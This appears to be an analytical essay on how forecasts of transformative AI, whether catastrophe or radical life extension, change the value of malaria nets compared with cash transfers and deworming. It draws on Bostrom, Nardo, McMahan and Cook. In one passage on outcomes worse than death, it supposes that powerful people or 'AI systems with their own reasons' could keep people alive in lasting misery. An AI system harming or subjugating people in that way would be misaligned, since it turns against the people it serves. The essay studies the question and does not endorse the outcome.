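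The median is a poor guide too. It stays at sixty years as long as neither catastrophe nor the good outcome has more than a 50% chance, so it would be the same whether one child in ten lived for a millennium or none did. But if the chance of catastrophe rises from 49% to 51%, the median drops from sixty years to five.

Nardo also considered someone who expected superintelligence within a year, with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity. If survivors lived 1,400 years, a saved child would gain 15 years on average, a quarter of the ordinary figure, so on length of life alone this person should value saving lives less than before. Nardo was uncertain about such cases and described an urgency about keeping people alive for the next ten years, because dying just before the medicine came would be such a loss. People who share this feeling will probably prefer the mean.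 But the feeling depends on imagining the future where the medicine comes, which has only a 1% chance in this example.

### Disasters that spare some people

Some disasters would fall between extinction and abundance, killing many people but not everyone. In the Cybernews survey, 38% of researchers thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use of AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons. An attack like this could kill millions without coming close to causing extinction.

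A 20% chance of a disaster that kills half the people where a child lives has the same direct effect on that child's chance of survival as a 10% chance of extinction. Poor rural areas might escape the effects of a war between rich countries, or of an attack on power grids, since they aren't connected to one. They might do worse in a pandemic because they have few hospitals and little money for vaccines. It would be overconfident to assume that the DRC would do either better or worse than other places.

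Which regions survive also affects g. If a disaster spares a Congolese village and destroys the laboratories and factories of richer countries, the child keeps an ordinary life but loses the chance of a treatment for ageing. Imports of medicine, fertiliser and fuel might also stop. The formula would still count the usual remaining years of life for this survivor, which may be too many.

### Outcomes worse than death

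Lasting subjugation is more troubling for a donor because it could make survival worse than death. One critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper considered inescapable servitude a typical result when developers nearly succeed in making AI safe. In this scenario, the powerful would align the AI with themselves and use it to rule everyone else permanently.

Another participant replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do everything better than people, and that merely selfish rulers might even give everyone a luxurious life if it cost them almost nothing. The critic answered that people seek power partly to feel dominant over others, a desire machines cannot satisfy. Neither offered a probability, and it is hard to see what one could be based on.

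The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as putting the risk of doom below 0.01%, but he told TVW that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Still, life under an authoritarian government is usually worth living, and many people live long lives under one, so a child saved in such a country has gained a great deal.

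Survival has negative value only if the bad years are terrible enough, and numerous enough, to outweigh the good ones. Two cases give very different answers, even though in both, catastrophe and the good outcome each have a 10% chance, the good outcome gives 1,400 years, and the expected total is 189 years before counting any terrible future.

In the earlier example, the terrible future also lasts 1,400 years, and each year of it is as bad as an ordinary year is good. Each percentage point of probability moved from the middle outcomes to the terrible future lowers the total by 14.6 years. The total falls below the ordinary sixty years when the terrible future has a 9% chance, and below zero at 13%. If each year were ten times as bad, a 1.4% chance would be enough to make the total negative.

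If the terrible future lasts only as long as an ordinary life, about 55 more years after transformative AI arrives, each percentage point of its probability reduces the expected value of the child's life by 1.1 good years. Even if every middle outcome, with a combined probability of 80%, turned out this way, the child's expected life would still be worth about 101 good years. A donor who expected no life extension and kept the 10% chance of catastrophe would get a negative total only if the chance of the terrible future were at least about half.

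The shorter version seems more plausible for the people whom malaria charities save. A child in Kinshasa would live for a thousand years only if somebody supplied the treatment, probably repeatedly. Rulers indifferent to the poor would have no reason to pay for it, so the people they neglected would die as people do now. Centuries of misery would require rulers, or AI systems with their own reasons, to deliberately keep their victims alive. That is possible, but it is a much narrower possibility than oppression in general.

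A donor who still gets a negative total would have to conclude the same about treating any hospital patient or putting a seat belt on any child, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Hardly anyone who worries about these futures accepts that, which suggests that they give the longest and worst outcomes a probability far below 1%. They may be right to, but they should then be equally suspicious of a 1% chance of 1,400 good years.

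## Deciding how to value very long lives

Two donors can agree on every forecast in the formula and still disagree about whether AI makes averting a death more valuable. In the base example, transformative AI is five years away, and catastrophe and the good outcome each have a 10% chance. A saved toddler can then expect 189 years instead of 60. This triples the value of averting the death only if the child's 900th year counts as much as the ninth. About three-quarters of the 189 years come from the chance of living longer than anyone ever has, and several common ethical views give such years little weight.

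### Discounting distant years

Economists often count a benefit for less the later it comes, but many of their reasons don't apply here. The formula already allows for the chance that the child dies first, and people being richer later is a reason to discount money, not years of life. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a year simply because it is further away. Bostrom tests rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year.

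A constant discount rate has the same effect on the sum as an extra yearly risk of death. At a rate of 3%, a life with a 1-in-1,400 yearly risk is therefore worth 1/(0.03 + 0.0007), or 32.6 discounted years. The 55 ordinary years that the child would otherwise have after arrival are worth (1 − e^(−0.03 × 55))/0.03, or 26.9. The break-even ratio is then 26.9/(32.6 − 26.9), or about 4.8 using unrounded values. The good outcome therefore has to be nearly five times as likely as catastrophe, whereas without discounting it could be one twenty-fourth as likely.

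The ratio of 4.8 assumes that an ordinary life lasts exactly 55 more years. Bostrom's models instead give ordinary lives a constant yearly risk of death. If the average is still 55 more years, an ordinary life is then worth only 20.8 discounted years, and the ratio falls to 1.8. But under a constant risk, more than a third of the children would die within 25 years, far more than die that young in Malawi, so the true ratio is closer to 4.8 than to 1.8.

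| Discount rate | 1,400 expected years | 55 ordinary years | Break-even ratio | Base example, as a multiple of an ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,400 | 55 | 0.04 | 3.15 |
| 1% | 93 | 42 | 0.8 | 1.02 |
| 1.5% | 64 | 37 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 33 | 27 | 4.8 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0.93 |

Even a 1% discount rate removes almost the whole gain. Discounting can turn the gain into a loss, but only a small one, because the child still has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A donor who discounts at 3% and accepts the other inputs should value averting the death about 7% less than usual, which is well within the uncertainty of GiveWell's estimates.

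Pure time preference has odd results. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about three million deaths 500 years from now. GiveWell's 2022 discount rate of 4% included no pure time preference, so a donor who applies it to the later centuries of a child's life is using a number that GiveWell set for other reasons.

Higher quality in the later years can also offset the discount. If each year after arrival is twice as good as an ordinary one, the 32.6 becomes 65.1 and the break-even ratio at 3% falls to 0.7. The base example is then worth slightly more than an ordinary life.

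### Whether each extra year is worth less

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Bostrom takes this as a sign that an extra decade is worth more to someone who would otherwise have thirty years left than to someone who would have 1,390. Health economists have estimated how fast the value of extra years falls as life gets longer by asking people to choose between shorter and longer lives. Their results fit a curve in which the value of a life is its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74 as his middle case.

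With that power, 1,405 years are worth about ten times as much as 60, although they are 23 times as long. The base example is then worth 1.85 times an ordinary life. The gentlest curve gives 2.3 and the steepest 1.6, and the break-even ratio stays between about 0.06 and 0.12. So risk aversion of the kind researchers have measured shrinks the gain but leaves most of the argument intact. But those measurements come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds for the eighth century of a life.

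Bostrom applies the curve to years he has already discounted. This makes little difference, because the long life, once discounted, is about as long as the ordinary one. At a 3% discount rate, the curve raises the break-even ratio from 4.8 to 5.8.

A logarithm curves much more sharply, since every doubling of total lifespan adds the same value. Nardo's model values lives this way. Living from age two to 62 is nearly five doublings, and living on to 1,407 adds only four and a half more. A child who dies in a catastrophe at seven loses a little over three doublings. The break-even ratio is therefore about 0.7, and the base example is worth only 3% more than an ordinary life.

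The logarithm has a serious flaw for comparing deaths at different ages, because the loss grows without limit as the age at death approaches zero. A child who dies at one day old misses far more doublings than one who dies at age two. The logarithm also makes AI matter more for adults. With the same inputs, saving a 40-year-old is worth about 1.4 times as much as it would be without AI.

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. On this view, a long life after transformative AI arrives adds almost nothing, and the value in the base example falls to about 0.92 of an ordinary life. Bostrom rejects the view because people may be confusing old age with the illness, loneliness and pain that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more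 than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence against ignoring years after seventy, but much weaker evidence that people would want a 900th year as much as an 81st.

The full cup view differs from the older idea of "fair innings", which holds that someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has had less than their fair share of life. If it became normal to live to 500, the fair share would presumably rise to 500. A child's death from malaria in 2028 would then look worse in hindsight, because the child would have missed several centuries that everyone else received.

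Giving priority to the worst off also favours the young. Someone who dies at two has had a much shorter life than someone who dies at 40, so anyone who gives extra weight to people with short total lives will still want to save the two-year-old first, even if both would live for centuries after transformative AI arrives. Bostrom tests whether years already lived should count by themselves. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to it. That seems right, but it doesn't help the 40-year-old, because the two people in his example would have equally long lives without the drug.

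### Why death is bad for the person who dies

The formula counts every year that a death takes away. Philosophers call this the deprivation account, because it holds that death is bad for what it deprives people of. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, accepts the general idea but rejects measuring the loss by simply subtracting the shorter life from the longer one. By that measure, the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan doubts that dying could be a worse loss for a fetus of 28 weeks than for a teenager. He also says the assumptions of the Global Burden of Disease study, an ongoing effort to measure health losses worldwide, imply that saving some very premature babies should come before saving a larger number of ten-year-olds, which he calls a terrible mistake.

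His alternative multiplies the amount of good life lost by how strongly the person at the time of death is tied to the person who would have lived it. The ties are mostly psychological, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character. *The badness of death and priorities in health*, which considers this account the most promising of its kind, adds language, expectations and values. The stronger the ties, the greater a person's stake in the future. A newborn has hardly any stake, but it grows quickly as the mind develops.

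A malaria donor has to decide how far to reduce the value of saving a small child. Happier Lives Institute's *The elephant in the bednet*, a report on choosing between extending lives and improving them, cites an estimate that switching to McMahan's account makes saving a five-year-old worth a fifth as much. GiveWell's weights already include a small reduction of this kind, since they count a newborn for less than a six-year-old. A donor who applied the full reduction to those weights would count part of it twice.

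Suppose a two-year-old's years also count for a fifth, which is probably generous, and an adult's count in full. Without AI, saving the toddler is worth 12 years and saving a 40-year-old is worth 36. If transformative AI arrives in five years, then after allowing for people who die before it does, the toddler's 187 expected years count as about 37 and the 40-year-old's 165 count in full. Saving the adult is then worth more than four times as much as saving the toddler, whereas the two were almost equal when every lost year counted equally. Nets save both, and on this view a large part of their value comes from the older people. If everyone over five in GiveWell's December 2024 grant resembled a 40-year-old, they would account for nearly two-thirds of its value even without AI.

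A single reduction like this lowers the value of the child's life but doesn't change the proportion by which AI raises it. If every later year counts for a fifth, 189 years are still about three times as valuable as sixty. The proportion changes only if the ties keep weakening over time, as McMahan thinks they normally do. If they halve every fifty years, the effect is the same as a discount rate of 1.4%, and the value in the base example drops to 0.98 of an ordinary life. If they halve every hundred years, it drops to 1.08. A 40-year-old's gain would also shrink, from more than four times the ordinary value to between 1.06 and 1.23 times.

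Nobody has measured such a rate, but *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* reports that people who imagined living far beyond a normal lifespan, with their ageing suspended, felt separate from that future self. This feeling doesn't show that the ties to that self would be weak, and McMahan's account concerns the ties themselves. People who lived for centuries might also remember more than people do now.

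McMahan's account may discount a toddler's distant future less than an adult's. By thirty, a person remembers nothing of being two, so a toddler's direct ties to any adult life are already weak. The toddler is linked to the adult mostly by a chain of overlapping ties, in which each year's memories and habits connect to the next. If such a chain counts for a lot, it can run for centuries as well as decades, and if it counts for little, so does the child's ordinary adulthood. Either way, the 300-year-old may be about as close to the toddler as the sixty-year-old is, and AI would still multiply the value of saving the child, though from a low starting point.

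John Broome objects to McMahan's view that, as he now judges it, dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him. The objection has more force if the saved child would spend a thousand years being glad to have survived. McMahan replies that such a backward-looking interest can never go unmet, because a baby who dies never comes to have it. He adds that if such merely possible interests gave people moral reasons to act, they would also give them reasons against contraception. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* responds to another critic, Tim Campbell, who objects to ranking a young adult's death as worse than a newborn's.

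The reply about contraception is strong, but a donor who accepts it should ignore nearly all of the satisfaction that a saved toddler would get from the centuries after transformative AI arrives, because almost none of it connects to anything the toddler now cares about. Someone who finds that hard to accept when the toddler would have a thousand happy years probably holds a version of the deprivation account.

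Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because by then there is nobody for it to be bad for. On his view, the only reasons to prevent a child's death from malaria are its effects on other people, above all the parents' grief, and the centuries the child might have lived are irrelevant.

### Whether new people could take the child's place

On an impersonal view, the child's years count only if they add to the total good in the world, whatever they are worth to the child. After transformative AI arrives, they might not add to it. A rich civilisation could create more happy people if it wanted them, and if its resources for human lives were limited, each survivor would use a share that would otherwise go to someone else.

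If the child's share comes entirely out of other people's, saving the child adds nothing after arrival in the good outcome. The base example then gives 0.5 years from catastrophe, 0.5 from the good outcome and 48 from everything in between, for a total of 49. On this view, the donation is worth no more if arrival goes well than if everyone dies, because in both cases saving the child adds only the five years before arrival.

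That conclusion holds only if years are equally valuable however people share them. With Bostrom's middle curve, sharing the same total years among one more person raises the overall value by about a quarter of the value of one long life, because the years everyone else gives up matter less to them than the survivor's share matters to the survivor. So saving the child adds some value even on an impersonal view with a fixed stock of resources.

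Replacement can also happen long before transformative AI arrives. If parents whose child survives go on to have half a child fewer on average, someone who counts only the total should halve the value of the net. On a person-affecting view, having fewer later births doesn't count against saving the child who is already alive.

The usual objection to this is that people are not replaceable. It would be terrible to kill a thousand infants even if their parents then had a thousand more who were equally happy. McMahan compares two acts that demand the same sacrifice. One saves a stranger of sixty who will then live to eighty. The other causes a person who would live to eighty to exist instead of a different person who would live to sixty. Each act produces twenty more years of good life, but most people think the reason to save the stranger is stronger. McMahan's explanation is that the stranger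 has an interest in those years, while people who never exist have no interests.

McMahan's argument against replaceability works best for adults. On his account, the death of someone who has only just begun to exist is much like that person never having existed, so the very young come closest to being replaceable. A two-year-old is well past that point but still far from having a sixty-year-old's interests. A donor therefore can't use the argument at full strength to show that toddlers aren't replaceable while rejecting the reduced value McMahan gives to saving them.

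McMahan also thinks the preference for existing people is weaker where suffering is concerned. Preventing great suffering in someone alive now may be only a little more important than ensuring that a future person's life doesn't contain it. If so, for a donor worried about terrible futures, the prospect of a long bad life counts nearly as much on an impersonal view as on a person-affecting one, even if the prospect of a long good life counts much less on the impersonal view.

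Few people need to choose only one view. McMahan believes there are both person-affecting and impersonal moral reasons, and that the reasons to benefit existing people are stronger in some cases. A donor whose confidence is split evenly between the person-affecting view (189 years) and the impersonal view with fixed resources (49 years) would get an average of 119 years, about twice the ordinary figure. This average assumes that a year represents the same amount of good on both views, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. On many impersonal views, the whole long-term future is also at stake, and the value of a single survivor looks tiny by comparison.

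### Small chances of enormous gains

Person-affecting views were once a way to avoid giving the far future overwhelming importance. Radical life extension weakens that defence, because some people alive now might live to enjoy the far future. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, argue that a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and of uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer, may be enough to make an existing person's expected well-being depend mainly on the far future. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) argues that if every copy of an uploaded mind counts as a continuation of the original person, one saved child might become an enormous population.

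Philosophers disagree about whether uploading counts as survival. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a surgeon transplants the two halves of one man's brain into two bodies. The man can't be both of the people who wake up, but Parfit argues that he keeps most of what matters in survival. Parfit also thought that someone who died painlessly as a perfect replica appeared would lose nothing. McMahan disagrees, because he thinks the ties that matter require the same working brain. A donor who agrees with McMahan should give uploading no weight as a benefit to the child.

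Such large numbers can overwhelm everything else. If a saved child has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion years of good life, that chance adds a thousand expected years, more than the total in the base example. The same chance of 1,400 years adds about half a day. The argument for saving lives before transformative AI arrives depends on a tiny chance if it uses Bostrom's earlier guess of billions of years, but not if it uses his 1,400 years.

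Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has uncomfortable implications. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper starts with someone who has one year left to live and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, with immediate death otherwise. That swap looks like a good deal, and so does the next one, for a hundred years at slightly lower odds, and the one after that. After 5,000 swaps, the person would have less than a 1% chance of surviving the day, but would live unimaginably long if they did. *Lifespan Dilemma* also describes how this series of reasonable steps leads to near-certain death.

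One way to limit the value of very long lives is to cap it, so that beyond some length extra years hardly count. Bostrom tests an exponential curve that does this. Applied directly to the years in the base example, the curve never gives a life more than the value of 250 years, and it makes the example worth about 1.3 times an ordinary life. Bostrom fitted the curve to discounted years, so this use of it is only a rough guide. He also notes that the power curve usually fits people's choices better.

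Beckstead and Thomas call theories with such a cap "timid" because they allow someone to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. A person already close to the cap would refuse a trillion more years if getting them raised the chance of dying by one in a million. The position of the cap also matters to the donor. If years count fully up to a limit and not at all after it, the base example comes to more than sixty years only if the limit is more than 115 years from now.

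Another option is to ignore very small chances. A donor could treat anything below 1% as zero, which would remove the good outcome for a pessimist and leave the base example unchanged. But the same rule would also exclude nets, because in GiveWell's Nigerian example, covering one child has about a 1-in-290 chance of averting a death. The programme works only because it covers many thousands of children. Judging the programme as a whole solves this problem for nets but not for the good outcome, because all the children share the same future. The rule also depends on how finely the donor divides the possibilities. A 2% chance of radical life extension disappears if the donor splits it into ten routes with a 0.2% chance each.

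The remaining response is to accept that one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Each swap can then be an improvement even though the last gamble is worse than the original year. This is little help to a donor trying to rank charities, because the ranking could be circular.

A theory that always maximizes the expected total, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, avoids all three problems but can recommend giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. For this decision, a moderate cap seems the least bad choice. It keeps small chances of billion-year lives from dominating the decision, while still letting a few centuries of healthy life count for much more than sixty years.

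### How each choice changes the base example

In the table, 1 means that averting a toddler's death is worth as much as it would be without transformative AI. Several views come from models that their authors use to explore a question, without endorsing the view.

| Ethical choice | Value of the base example | Who defends or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Every lost year counts equally | 3.15 | Bostrom, in his simplest model; McMahan argues against it |
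| Discount years at 3% | 0.93 | Bostrom, as a test |
| Discount at 3%, with years after arrival twice as good | 1.03 | Bostrom, as a test |
| Value rises with length to the power 0.74 | 1.85 | Bostrom, from health economics |
| Value rises with the logarithm of total lifespan | 1.03 | Nardo |
| Years after about seventy add almost nothing | 0.92 | Bostrom describes and rejects it |
| Ties to one's later self halve every fifty years | 0.98 | McMahan defends the principle; the rate is illustrative |
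| Smooth cap equal to 250 years | 1.3 | Bostrom, as a test of a different curve |
| Only the total matters, and survivors share fixed resources | 0.82 | Some critics of Nardo's argument |
| Half confidence in equal years, half in the fixed total | 2.0 | Donors who divide their confidence between moral views |
| Death is not bad for the person who dies | The child's own years count for nothing | Epicurus |

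## Choosing between saving lives and raising incomes

AI also changes the value of alternatives to malaria nets, such as cash transfers, or deworming to raise children's later wages. Nardo argued that anyone who expects superintelligence within a few decades should choose saving lives over both. The argument is strong against deworming to raise wages decades from now, but its strength against cash transfers depends on how soon the money helps people and how likely catastrophe is.

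### Nardo's model

Nardo compares two ways to spend $5,000. One saves a five-year-old in Zambia from dying of malaria. The other gives five Kenyan families $1,000 each, about a year's salary. In the model, a life's score is the natural logarithm of its total welfare, and a donation is worth how much it raises people's scores. An ordinary life lasts 80 years, with one unit of welfare a year. With probability p, superintelligence arrives in 50 years, and survivors then live to 1,000 with 1,000 units of welfare a year. Nardo says these numbers are made up.

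Without superintelligence, the donation raises the child's lifetime welfare from 5 to 80, a gain of ln 80 − ln 5, or 2.77. With superintelligence, the child gets 50 ordinary years and 950 extraordinary ones, so the donation raises lifetime welfare from 5 to 950,050, a gain of ln 950,050 − ln 5, or 12.15.

The Kenyan adults live whether or not they receive the cash. Nardo counts ten of them and assumes that the transfer gives each one an extra unit of welfare every year until they die or superintelligence arrives. Without superintelligence, each adult's lifetime welfare doubles from 80 to 160, a gain of 0.69. With it, the transfer adds 50 units to 950,050, a gain of 0.000053.

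| Chance of superintelligence (p) | Saving the child | Cash for ten adults | Cash, rescaled to tie at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 3.47 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 12.15 | 0.00053 | 0.0002 |

In Nardo's version, saving the child is worth more than giving cash once p exceeds about 25%, and about 23,000 times as much at p = 1. But Nardo asks readers to imagine a donor who is indifferent between the two options before thinking about AI. They should therefore be equal at p = 0, but in the model cash is worth 2.5 times as much. The last column corrects this by multiplying the value of cash by 0.4. Saving the child is then worth more at any p above zero, which strengthens Nardo's case.

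The assumption that life becomes a thousand times better matters more, accounting for more than half of the 12.15. If survivors lived to 1,000 at ordinary welfare, the gain would be 5.3. The improvement would also probably be much smaller under GiveWell's weights, where an income a hundred times higher makes a year only about four times as good.

### Adding catastrophe to the model

Nardo claims that the argument still holds with an 80% chance of extinction and a 10% chance each of extreme longevity and business as usual, but the calculation does not include a catastrophe. To test the claim, we can assume that extinction happens on the date when superintelligence would have arrived.

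If that date is 50 years away, extinction kills the saved child at 55, and the gain in that outcome is ln 55 − ln 5, or 2.4. Weighting the three outcomes gives about 3.4 for saving the child and 2.5 for the rescaled cash. If the date is five years away, extinction kills the child at ten and the gain is 0.69, so saving the child is worth 2.05, while cash is still worth 2.5. The claim therefore fails when superintelligence is close.

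Cash keeps its value because the model ignores the years the adults have already lived, so doubling someone's welfare for five years counts as much as doubling it for fifty. The model does count the child's first five years, which makes the comparison inconsistent. Suppose the adults are 30 and have had one unit of welfare a year. If extinction comes in five years, they end up with 35 units without the transfer and 40 with it, a gain of 0.13 in logs instead of 0.69. In an ordinary life the transfer would raise the total from 80 to 130, a gain of 0.49. With cash rescaled again to tie at p = 0, it is worth about 0.9 when extinction may be five years away, and saving the child is worth more than twice as much.

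That result still assumes one transfer doubles a person's welfare for life, and the evidence on cash doesn't support this. The charity GiveDirectly sends each household about $1,000 by mobile phone. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that recipients consume 76% more in the first year. The gains over the next nine years add up to 134% of the first year's gain, so about 43% of the total comes in year one. Newer follow-up data suggest the gains last longer, but GiveWell gives those data little weight until other researchers have checked them.

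If the later gains were spread evenly, 68% of the total would arrive within five years. The true share is probably higher, because the gains fade. Most of the benefit would therefore reach the families before an early catastrophe. An extra good year is also a larger part of a life that ends at 35 than of one that ends at 80. Cash comes out ahead when the model is rerun with these gains and cash is again rescaled to tie at p = 0.

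| How the model treats cash | Arrival in 50 years: child | Arrival in 50 years: cash | Arrival in 5 years: child | Arrival in 5 years: cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles welfare for life, past years ignored | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| Doubles welfare for life, 30 past years counted | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.9 |
| Gains spread over ten years, 30 past years counted | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 3.7 |

If transformative AI is 50 years away, all three versions give the same answer. If it is five years away, the answer changes twice as the treatment of cash improves. The last row is the most realistic, but it still starts with a donor who is indifferent between nets and cash, whereas a donor who follows GiveWell would favor nets. GiveWell values the effects of $1 million in cash transfers at about 11,000 units, or 55 units for every $5,000. About half of that comes from recipients' own consumption, and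 most of the rest comes from their spending, which raises incomes in nearby villages. In the Nigerian example, $5,000 spent on nets averts deaths worth about 98 units. If cash starts at 55/98 of the value of nets, the 3.7 falls to about 2.1, and the two options are almost equal.

### When cash beats nets

Many people will reject the logarithm of lifetime welfare for comparisons like this because, taken literally, it makes feeding a hungry woman next year almost worthless if she will live to 1,000. The alternative is to add up years and GiveWell's units, and to count a year of hunger as equally bad however long the person will live.

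Suppose arrival is five years away. The saved child's expected years follow from the earlier formula, and a donor who values averting a death in proportion to years can scale the 98 units to match. For cash, suppose that whatever gains remain after five years are lost both in a catastrophe and in the good outcome, because the recipients are then either dead or already rich. Cash loses about a third of its value in those futures, and nothing if neither happens. It overtakes nets at these chances of catastrophe:

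| The good outcome | Chance of catastrophe above which cash beats nets |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 60% |
| 5% chance of a 150-year lifespan | 71% |
| 1% chance of 1,400 post-arrival years | 90% |
| 2% chance of 1,400 post-arrival years | Never |

The thresholds are probably a little low. GiveWell's further adjustments make Nigerian nets cheaper per life saved than the 98 units imply, and the calculation leaves out the effect of nets on the income of children who survive. The thresholds also assume that cash benefits nearby villages as quickly as it benefits recipients.

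The table sets out a choice Nardo described, assuming superintelligence within a year and a 99% chance of extinction. One option would remove a 10% risk of dying from malaria that year, and the other would double Nardo's consumption for the year. The risk is 10% because ten people get cash for every child saved. Nardo preferred to remove the malaria risk.

If the long life lasts 1,000 years, removing the risk of malaria is worth up to 10% of 11 years, or 1.1 years. GiveWell values a healthy year as much as 2.3 years of doubled consumption, so one year of doubled consumption is worth about 0.43 healthy years. Nardo's preference therefore makes sense, but only because of the 1% chance of the long life. Without that chance, avoiding malaria would be worth at most 0.1 years, and the money would be the better choice.

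Cash also saves some lives. A trial in Kenya found that cash transfers cut deaths among children under five by 45%. GiveWell halves that effect in its estimate, and the averted deaths then make up about 8% of the programme's value. If AI tripled the value of averting a death, as in the base example, the value of cash would rise by about 16%, far less than the value of nets.

### Programmes that pay off at once

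Tristan Cook's 2022 model addresses the more general question of how a funder of global health or animal welfare should divide money as AGI gets closer. It separates "fast" programmes, which do all their good immediately, from "slow" ones, which go on producing benefits for years. Cook's examples of fast programmes are pain relief and paying people to eat fewer animal products for a while, and the slow examples are animal welfare laws and education that raises later earnings.

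The donor has money M, earns interest at rate r, and spends F a year on fast programmes and S on slow ones. Slow programmes build up a stock of benefits, B, which wears away at rate λ. A dash marks the rate of change over time:

M′ = rM − F − S

B′ = a × S^α − λB

The constant a sets how much good slow spending does, and α allows for diminishing returns, so a second million dollars does less good than the first. The donor then chooses F and S over time to make this total as large as possible:

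Value = ∫ [(b × F)^β + B] × P(no AGI by t) dt

The constants b and β play the same role for fast spending as a and α do for slow spending. Cook also discounts for other risks and includes a chance that the donor gets a year's warning of AGI, in which case the donor spends everything left on fast programmes.

The last factor produces the main result. It multiplies each year's benefits by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived, which shrinks benefits far in the future the most. In Cook's first example, the best fast programmes do five times as much good in their first year as the best slow ones, but only a quarter as much in the long run. This would be true of a slow programme that does one unit of good in its first year and loses 5% of its effect each year. It would eventually do 20 units of good, compared with five for the fast programme, but would take about six years to reach five. A donor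 certain that AGI would arrive before then should fund the fast programme.

Cook's example gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and 75% by 2061. Moving those dates to 2030 and 2040, with everything else unchanged, increased spending on fast programmes. The earlier dates are close to the current Metaculus forecast. Cook warned that the model was sensitive to its inputs and meant to illustrate the idea rather than guide decisions.

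The model would give the wrong answer if applied unchanged to malaria nets. It would treat a saved child's sixty years of life as the slowest benefit and count any years remaining when AGI arrives as lost. Those years are lost in a catastrophe, but in the good outcome most of the benefit begins when AGI arrives, and if neither happens, the child's ordinary life continues. To cover nets, the sum would need an extra term for what survivors gain when AGI arrives, like the gZ term in the formula for expected years.

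Earlier arrival of AI therefore strengthens the case for pain relief over nets when the donor thinks catastrophe is likely and the good outcome is close to impossible. If AI arrives in five years, with an 80% chance of catastrophe and no chance of the good outcome, a saved child has an expected 16 years of life left, about 27% of the usual sixty. A pain relief programme that ordinarily does a third as much good per dollar as nets would then be better. If there is instead a 1% chance that the child lives 1,400 years after AI arrives, the expected figure is about 29 years, and pain relief would ordinarily have to do at least half as much good per dollar as nets to be the better choice.

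Cash falls between Cook's two types, because it delivers 43% of its gains in the first year and the rest within ten years. Deworming is much slower, since nearly all of its estimated value comes from wages that treated children earn as adults. If transformative AI arrives before those children start work, a donor who gives catastrophe and the good outcome a 10% chance each should cut the value of deworming by about a fifth. At 50% for catastrophe and 10% for the good outcome, the cut is 60% for deworming but only about a fifth for cash.

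Nardo lists Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, next to GiveDirectly as a charity that raises welfare. But GiveWell recommends the supplements mainly because they prevent child deaths, so they belong with life-saving programs, and Nardo's argument supports them.

### Whether GiveWell's discount rate is too low

GiveWell (2020), a rough internal document, explains how GiveWell's researchers chose the 4% discount rate. Rising incomes account for 1.7 percentage points of the rate, assuming that consumption grows by 3% a year. One of the two researchers who worked on the rate would have preferred 6%, but considered 4% reasonable.

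*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* proposes a 7% discount rate, which would cut the value of deworming charities by 45–46%. A 5% rate, which fits a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2059, would cut it by 19%. The cuts are large because a higher rate takes more value from a benefit the later it starts and the longer it lasts. For example, a wage gain that begins in eight years and lasts for forty loses about 46% of its value when the rate rises from 4% to 7%.

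The commenter who wanted to discount life-saving programmes only for catastrophe was asking for something close to GiveWell's existing method. According to the 2020 document, GiveWell does not discount mortality benefits. The 4% rate mostly applied to the higher earnings that healthier children would have later. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, those long-term income effects now make up 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. If a 7% rate cut them by 45%, a typical top charity would lose about 9–14% of its value, far less than deworming would. The donor could separately adjust the value of averting deaths, using e and g.

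The commenter also thought that the chance of transformative AI was too high to use as a discount rate, since AI that didn't cause extinction might take years to affect the poorest countries. The post's author accepted that a lag would weaken the conclusion, but doubted that it would change the rate much. The author had been imagining a world that moved quickly to collapse or to growth of at least 20% a year. The author also admitted that the rate shouldn't be constant. A proper model would track the chance, year by year, that no such change had yet happened, as P(no AGI by t) does in Cook's version.

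In 2023, GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which recommended 4.3%, mainly because of a higher forecast of economic growth. The review kept the 1.4 percentage points for uncertainty, which were roughly in line with other estimates. Organisations linked to effective altruism used figures from 0.1% to 2.3% for existential risk alone. The review also describes GiveWell as discounting health benefits by only the 1.4%, so GiveWell may have changed its practice after 2020, or the two documents may mean different things by health benefits. If GiveWell applies the 1.4% to health benefits, a donor who also adjusts for AI should first remove the part that covers AI, to avoid counting the risk of catastrophe twice.

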